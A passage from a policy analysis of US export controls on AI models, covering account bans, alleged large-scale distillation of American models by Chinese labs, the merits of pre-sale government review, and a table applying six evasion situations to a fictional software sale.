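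Anthropic's ownership ban is broader in one way than BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers only companies whose owners are on certain government lists. A Singaporean subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company may be an eligible buyer under export law and still be barred from opening an Anthropic account. If it opens one under a false name, Anthropic can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but BIS would have no obvious violation to punish.

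These bans have been easy to get around. In a warning published on 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to hide their locations, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

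Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese laboratories, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, and it suggests why such activity is hard to spot. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

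There is strong evidence that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. The agencies' further claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' work and not a supplement to it, is harder to assess. Some of the details they give are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both had first appeared. Later versions of V3 might explain this. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot either extracted the data very quickly or added it late in K3's training.

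Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, whose evidence outsiders can check. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. This shows how a developer can pay for an answer once and keep using it. But the dataset is small, and the documents don't show how much distillation has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models.

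People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Both sides have an interest in their answer. Reuters also noted that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, which makes the official's claim harder to accept in full.

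AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, which examined more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. The American controls on support for military intelligence could apply to some of this work, but only if the provider knew about it, and a provider wouldn't know if it thought it was serving a software company in Singapore.

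Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the September warning by threatening sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounts to stealing intellectual property. China rejected the accusations. An Entity List designation would make it harder for these companies to buy chips and software, but it might not stop them from using a hosted model, because that may not be an export. Treasury sanctions would fit the problem better because they can cover services, but they would do much more damage to trade with companies as large as Alibaba.

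In the meantime, developers have to protect themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Innocent customers might get worse answers as a result, without knowing that the provider suspects them. Reviewing a model before its release would do little about distillation, since its answers are valuable to a rival because the model works well.

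### Should officials review more items before sale?

A review before sale can catch a mistake while it can still be fixed. This matters most for weights, because a buyer can keep copying them indefinitely. Officials may also know about threats that the seller doesn't. The seller also has a commercial reason to choose the more convenient classification. The Huawei case is good evidence that checking names against a list isn't enough when a customer can misdescribe the item.

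But reviewers miss things, as the testers of Fable 5 missed the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Reviews also go out of date. If the code checker's developer releases a new model every month and each review takes thirty days, officials finish each review about when the next model is ready.

The foundry rule gives some idea of the delay. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing a Nikkei Asia report through another outlet, says TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether they complied with the November rule. TSMC hadn't confirmed this. BIS has also had difficulty keeping up. In April 2026 it extended the deadline for designers, saying it needed more time to process applications, although it expected the extension to add only 20 approved designers.

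A broad rule also covers many harmless products. Chipmakers have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years, and the chips go into televisions and cars as well as data centres. A source told Nikkei Asia that the new rule would affect start-ups in many Asian countries. A presumption for software would probably be even broader, because software lacks even a rough physical measure of what it can do.

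Secrecy makes the burden of review harder to judge. BIS keeps applications confidential, partly to protect trade secrets, so other companies can't learn what standard it applied. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia by private letter that it needed an export licence to sell its H20 chips to China. According to Mondaq, the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing, in which the company reported a $5.5 billion charge. Item reviews can also turn into informal control over customers. In June 2026, OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over some of its customers without any published rule.

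Foreign buyers who dislike waiting for a review can often use another model. Tobin reports in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that when OpenAI blocked China in 2024, programmers there switched to open models, mostly from the American company Meta. Chinese companies have since produced strong open models. By mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Its users probably care more about price than most companies do, so this figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. Still, if a review delays an ordinary American model, the only effect may be that a customer in Brazil downloads a Chinese one instead.

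The case for review is therefore strongest when a mistake would be permanent, there are few products to examine and no foreign product is nearly as good. The weights of the most advanced closed models meet these conditions for the months before an open model catches up. The code checker meets none of them, and for software like it, letting the seller classify the product and penalising mistakes is reasonable. Enforcement is the weak part, because BIS doesn't routinely examine EAR99 classifications even after the sale. Checking a sample each year would cost much less than reviewing every product in advance, and would give careless sellers a reason to take more care.

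The table applies the six situations to the fictional sale. The buyer is the unlisted Norwegian company, the product starts as EAR99, and BIS hasn't sent the seller a letter.

| Situation | Installed program | Weights file with add-on | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong self-classification | Breach if the correct entry required an export licence or a filing for Norway | Same, but few entries could cover the weights | Usually no control, because the seller delivers no copy |
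| Change after classification | No control while it stays EAR99; breach if it becomes an encrypted attack tool and the seller doesn't file | No control unless the new weights contain listed technology | Usually no control, though BIS could intervene by letter |
| Division into parts | No control if the parts and the whole are all EAR99 | No control; a published base model is outside the EAR and the add-on is EAR99 | Doesn't arise, because the buyer receives no parts |
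| Hosted access in place of delivery | No control to avoid, since the seller could send a copy | Same | No control for this buyer; lawful avoidance, on the older BIS reading, for one on the Entity List |
| Buyer passes it on | Breach if it goes to a company on the Entity List without an export licence | Same, and the seller is less likely to notice | Sharing the account breaks the contract; the position under export law is unclear |
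| Outputs train a rival model | Usually no export control; the product licence may forbid it | Same, and the seller can't see the outputs | Same, but the seller may notice unusual use |
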